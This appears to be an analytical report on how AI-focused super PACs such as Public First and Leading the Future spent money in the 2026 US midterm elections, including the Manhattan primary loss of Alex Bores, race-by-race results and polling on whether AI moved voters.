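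In most races, the super PACs' ads were about subjects other than AI. The Bores race was the main exception. Jobs and Democracy PAC told voters there that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written the RAISE Act in response. By Citation Needed's tally, more than half of the network's election spending went to this race, so AI probably had a larger share of the ad budget than the number of candidates would suggest. Public First Action's issue ads for Blackburn and Representative Josh Gottheimer also discussed AI or AI bills directly.

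Leading the Future's ads were much the same. An ad for Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon praised her for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* identifies her as one of the group's endorsed candidates. Its ads for two former members of Congress in Illinois promoted their votes for the Affordable Care Act. In Texas it came a little closer to discussing AI, with references to "American innovation" and technology investment to "defeat China". It attacked AI regulation openly in its campaign against Bores. One early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

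Carson told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind", and that worries about the cost of living and corruption are "inseparable from AI". The first point is a good reason to advertise on other issues, but the second would be more convincing if the ads had explained the connection. A candidate who wins on immigration has promised voters nothing about AI, although Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told the Texas Tribune that candidates usually notice who is spending on their behalf. Still, Carson said in an article by Calvin that Public First would welcome another fight like the one over Bores because it "raised AI safety as a salient issue".

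### State races

Public First has little recorded activity in state races. Its clearest involvement was promoting Blackburn and Donalds, two members of Congress who were running for governor. AI groups put most of their early money into congressional races while considering state contests, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation sparks super PAC battle in midterm elections*. By August they were also trying to influence some state races, according to Jenkins' *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Leading the Future had committed $5 million to Donalds' campaign, and a PAC backed by Meta, Facebook's owner, had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas.

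The offices that Axios listed for the questionnaire did not include state legislators, which is surprising because the network wants to protect state AI laws and state legislators write them. It is also strange that both networks promoted Donalds. Either one of them misjudged him, or his views on AI were broad enough to suit both.

### Were these the right candidates?

Critics can point to many of the super PACs' choices. Singer's campaign memo didn't mention AI, Mealer supported a framework that Public First had reason to oppose, and Maloy used to work for Stewart. Foushee, Maloy and Ricketts were sitting members of Congress. NBC News described De La Cruz and Mealer as heavy favourites in their primaries, though De La Cruz ended up in a runoff and needed more help than that description suggests. Kovacevich's rule, that Public First rewards politicians who lead on AI regulation, fits Bores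 and Blackburn better than most of the candidates the super PACs chose.

The main defence is that AI legislation will almost certainly require a bipartisan compromise because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as WYSU's report points out. Stewart told Deseret News that regulating AI is "an 80/20 issue" and "not particularly partisan". If Public First had stayed out of Republican primaries, Leading the Future would also have had less competition there. Its Republican super PAC accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending in Texas's congressional races through mid-March. Incumbents can also be useful. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that new members may have little influence on which policies the next Congress adopts.

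This is a good argument for supporting Republicans, but it does not explain why Public First chose these particular ones. A Republican who wants weak national rules may vote for preemption regardless of who paid for the ads. The 60-vote threshold also applies only in the Senate, and most of the super PACs' money went to House candidates. The $15 million project, which featured three senators, fits the argument better.

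## What the spending achieved

About half of what the network's super PACs spent on elections went to Alex Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district on 23 June 2026. In November the Democrats the network backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so it is hard to tell from the results what the money achieved.

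### The Manhattan primary

Bores, the state assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, was running for the seat of retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future began attacking him in late 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million by 19 February and that Jobs and Democracy PAC responded with an initial $450,000.

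Published totals for the race differ, mostly because they count different groups:

- Citation Needed lists $13.2 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $8.1 million for Leading the Future's campaign against Bores. Together they make the $21.3 million that Sledge calculated for the two networks.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The $19 million covers pro-safety groups in general. Some of the difference may be from Dream NYC, an ally of the network that Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, links to staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.
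- Stan puts Public First's own share at about $15 million. Adding Leading the Future's $8.1 million gives roughly the "more than $23 million" reported by WYSU (2026). It isn't clear why this share is nearly $2 million higher than Citation Needed's.

Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Neither network had spent heavily to elect him, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

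Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress considered the result an embarrassment for Public First, which had wanted to claim that it elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. When Carson argued that the fight had made AI safety a bigger issue, Kovacevich replied, in the article by Calvin, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) was more favorable to Carson's side, finding no simple pattern of super PAC money getting results and no sign that future candidates would avoid AI safety.

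Bores, Leading the Future's target, lost, but it is doubtful that the group's money was the reason. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor he once worked for. WYSU thought the flood of ads had mainly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Because Bores was likely to lose anyway, his defeat is weak evidence about whether Public First's support works, though the group chose to spend $13 million or more on the race.

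The result probably did less to frighten supporters of AI regulation than Leading the Future had hoped. Lasher co-sponsored the same law, and the industry left him alone. A legislator could reasonably conclude that voting for an AI bill is safe and that only the person leading it is at risk. That could still slow legislation, since every bill needs someone to lead it.

### The other races

Gage's guide, published by the Higher Ground Institute and updated three days after the general election, says of the Public First network that "its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost". The table below combines the guide's results with those in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Most amounts come from White or from the tally by Citation Needed, which White runs. The figure for Mealer comes from the Texas Tribune.

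| Candidate | Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York, 12th district | $13.2 million | Lost the primary |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against his opponent | Won the seat |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania, 7th district | See below | Won the seat |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio, 7th district | See below | Won the seat |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California, 11th district | See below | Won the seat |
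| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 | Kept the seat |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida, 25th district | $1.6 million, including $740,300 against a primary rival | Lost in November |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas, 35th district | $1.5 million | Lost in November |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 | Lost in November |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Texas, 9th district | $234,000 by mid-March | Lost in November |

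Brooks, Poindexter and Wiener can't have received much, because only about $3 million of Jobs and Democracy PAC's $18.5 million is left after its spending on Bores, Valerie Foushee, Colin Allred and the Colorado race.

Gage's summary is right about the general election, but it leaves out Bores, the Democrat who mattered most to the network. He accounted for about 70% of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending. Together, the races of Bores and the four Republicans who lost in November took at least $17.5 million of the network's $26.4 million in election spending, so about two thirds went to races where its candidate did not win a seat.

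The Republicans did well until November. Singer, De La Cruz, Marques and Mealer all won their party's nomination, and most of the money went into those primaries. Primaries are a better test of what money can do than general elections, because the candidates all belong to the same party and a national swing can't decide the result. But De La Cruz and Mealer started as heavy favourites and may have won without the network's help. The network more likely made a difference for Singer, because it spent so much both for him and against his rival, but he then lost to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had backed. Leading the Future, the industry's network, therefore got the result it wanted in Florida as well as in Manhattan.

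White separated contested seats from safe ones. Among the contested races that had been called by the morning after the election, she listed three with Public First money:

- **Colorado's 8th district.** Rutinel, who ran on a platform of regulating AI, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. This was the network's best result, and Carson had named the race in advance as a place where he would welcome another fight with Leading the Future. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had also spent $977,000 helping Rutinel in his primary.
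- **Nebraska.** Ricketts survived an unexpectedly hard challenge from the independent Dan Osborn. The network had helped him only in his primary. Fairshake, the crypto network, spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election, so Public First can claim very little of the credit.
- **Alabama's 2nd district.** Marques lost to the Democrat Shomari Figures, even though a new map favoured Republicans.

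Bloomberg reportedly counted 10 winners among 17 candidates backed by the network, which is compatible with the five winners and five losers in the table. But a win rate is a poor measure of a super PAC, because a group can raise it by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, which boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Public First did less of this than Fairshake, and its win rate was correspondingly lower.

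### How much did the network spend?

Public First has reportedly claimed to have spent more than $63 million, well over twice the $26.4 million that Transformer's tracker shows for the network's two partisan super PACs. Both figures could be right, because the trackers leave out most of Public First Action's own spending. Its $15 million project for Republicans would account for a good part of the difference.

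*AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, another tracker, warns that spending by 501(c)(4) groups may not appear for months and that some state spending appears only in periodic bulk filings. It presents its own total as a minimum. The $63 million figure would also be consistent with the tax rules, because election spending would make up only about two fifths of it. But outsiders cannot check it without an itemised list, and it may include ordinary running costs.

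Totals for the whole field are also uncertain. Gage, using Transformer's data to 6 November, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that want more regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side. White's tracker put the total at $79 million. PaidForPolitics put spending by Leading the Future's network alone at $36.0 million by 11 November, more than Gage's figure for the entire industry side. This may be partly because some spending had not yet reached the data Gage used. For the South Carolina Senate race, for example, she found $3.2 million in FEC records and $4.8 million in press reports.

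According to Gage's figures, the pro-regulation groups outspent their opponents. Carson had initially expected to have half as much money as the industry. Public First accounted for roughly 60% of the pro-regulation total, and the rest came from groups that mostly appeared later.

### Did AI move votes?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, including Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might win 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, by some measures their best result since Watergate. In a year like this, a group that backed Democrats and Republicans at random would also have seen its Democrats win and its Republicans lose.

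Incumbency makes the money's effect even harder to see. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support sitting members, who overwhelmingly win. The network backed incumbents Ricketts, Foushee and Celeste Maloy. When a group backs likely winners, it takes a very large number of races to show that its money made any difference, and Public First entered fewer than about twenty.

The best evidence that AI mattered to voters is an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Other polls suggest the issue was a low priority. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported shortly before the election that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. Earlier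 research by the polling firm Blue Rose, reported by Rogelberg, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues.

These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. A voter can call several things major factors but name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that in the 56% poll, more people cited other factors than AI, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. AI was probably one of many issues voters considered, and rarely the deciding one.

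Another weakness of the exit poll as evidence for Public First is that it asked about AI and data centres together, and Defending Our Values PAC is neutral on data centres. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day, which suggests that much of the 56% reflected concern about electricity bills and construction. The network's main priorities, such as safety testing and chip exports, may have contributed little to that figure.

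Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at that point had records favouring rapid AI adoption. Republicans in general were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, so showing that the position lost them votes would require comparing the losers with Republicans who kept similar seats.

In response to the low rankings, Carson wrote that politics is "about stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the ...". Hashim and colleagues compared AI to gun safety and abortion, which most voters have never ranked among their top five issues but which have enough single-issue supporters to swing elections. The argument is sound in principle, because half a percent of voters can decide a very close race if nearly all of them switch sides or would otherwise have stayed at home.

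It is much less clear that Public First found or created voters who choose candidates based on AI. Most of its super PAC ads were about other subjects, such as immigration raids, and would do little to sway those voters. The Bores campaign did discuss AI, at great length and expense, but it lost.

Candidates themselves may have done more to make AI an election issue. *The AI Election* (2026), a study by the anti-Big Tech advocacy group Tech Oversight, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads on "tech accountability". It cites estimates of $60 million in spending on these ads, compared with only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight has an interest in reporting a high number. But Hashim and colleagues also found that tech and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, and that House Democrats' campaign committee raised AI and data centres in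 its public guidance for almost half of the key battleground races. Campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so Democratic strategists evidently thought this one worked.

This didn't always help Public First's own candidates. One of the ads in Tech Oversight's collection attacked Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta.

### Leading the Future's retreat

Leading the Future did worse in November, losing all three of the competitive general-election races it entered, by Gage's count. The largest was South Carolina's Senate race, where it supported Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The group also backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. All three candidates were Republicans, so the Democratic wave is as good an explanation for these losses as for Public First's.

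There are better reasons to think the industry's money had become a burden. Democrats ran an ad attacking Buckhout for accepting it, as Daniel Eth had predicted would happen to candidates backed by Leading the Future. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a staff revolt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

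Leading the Future also spent less than its opponents had feared. It had more than $31 million at the end of June, spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Sledge suggested that the Manhattan primary had forced the industry to keep a lower profile. If so, Public First's $13 million may have had an effect after all, by making the attack on Bores so costly and visible that Leading the Future did not want to repeat it. But growing public anger over data centres would also have given the group reason to be cautious.

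### The groups that attacked

Two newer groups on the pro-regulation side had perfect records in the general election. They mostly tried to defeat candidates, whereas Public First mostly tried to elect them.

Guardrails Alliance draws its money from AI workers and teachers' unions and had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to Curi. All five of its general-election targets lost, including Buckhout, against whom it spent $612,000. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group led by Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. All six of its targets lost, including Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported $2.5 million in ads against the two senators.

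Gage calls this "11 for 11", but Husted was on both lists, so the groups defeated ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. Tomorrow Together announced its Senate ads less than two weeks before the election. By then it was much easier to see who was in trouble than it had been in the spring, when Public First was choosing Republicans for their primaries.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race is weak evidence that the spending worked. Some Democrats had warned that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

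The attackers' approach is simpler than Public First's because it only has to make industry support look dangerous, but it does less to build a majority for any particular law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with 56 Democratic senators, a bill would need at least four Republicans. Most of the Republicans Public First tried to elect to the House will not be there.

### Plans for 2028

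Both networks say they will continue. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said "We showed our might." Leading the Future called its work "a multi-cycle effort" and said 2028 would show "who actually cares". Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

Public First may have more left to spend than its rival, Leading the Future, which has $20 million. Public First's own figures suggest it has raised over $100 million and spent about $63 million, which would leave nearly $40 million. Some of that could be Anthropic's money, which cannot go towards electing candidates.

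Carson may not be there to spend the money. Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026) cites a 13 November Politico report that he was likely to run for president, with encouragement from like-minded donor groups. The ban on coordination would presumably require him to give up Jobs and Democracy PAC first.
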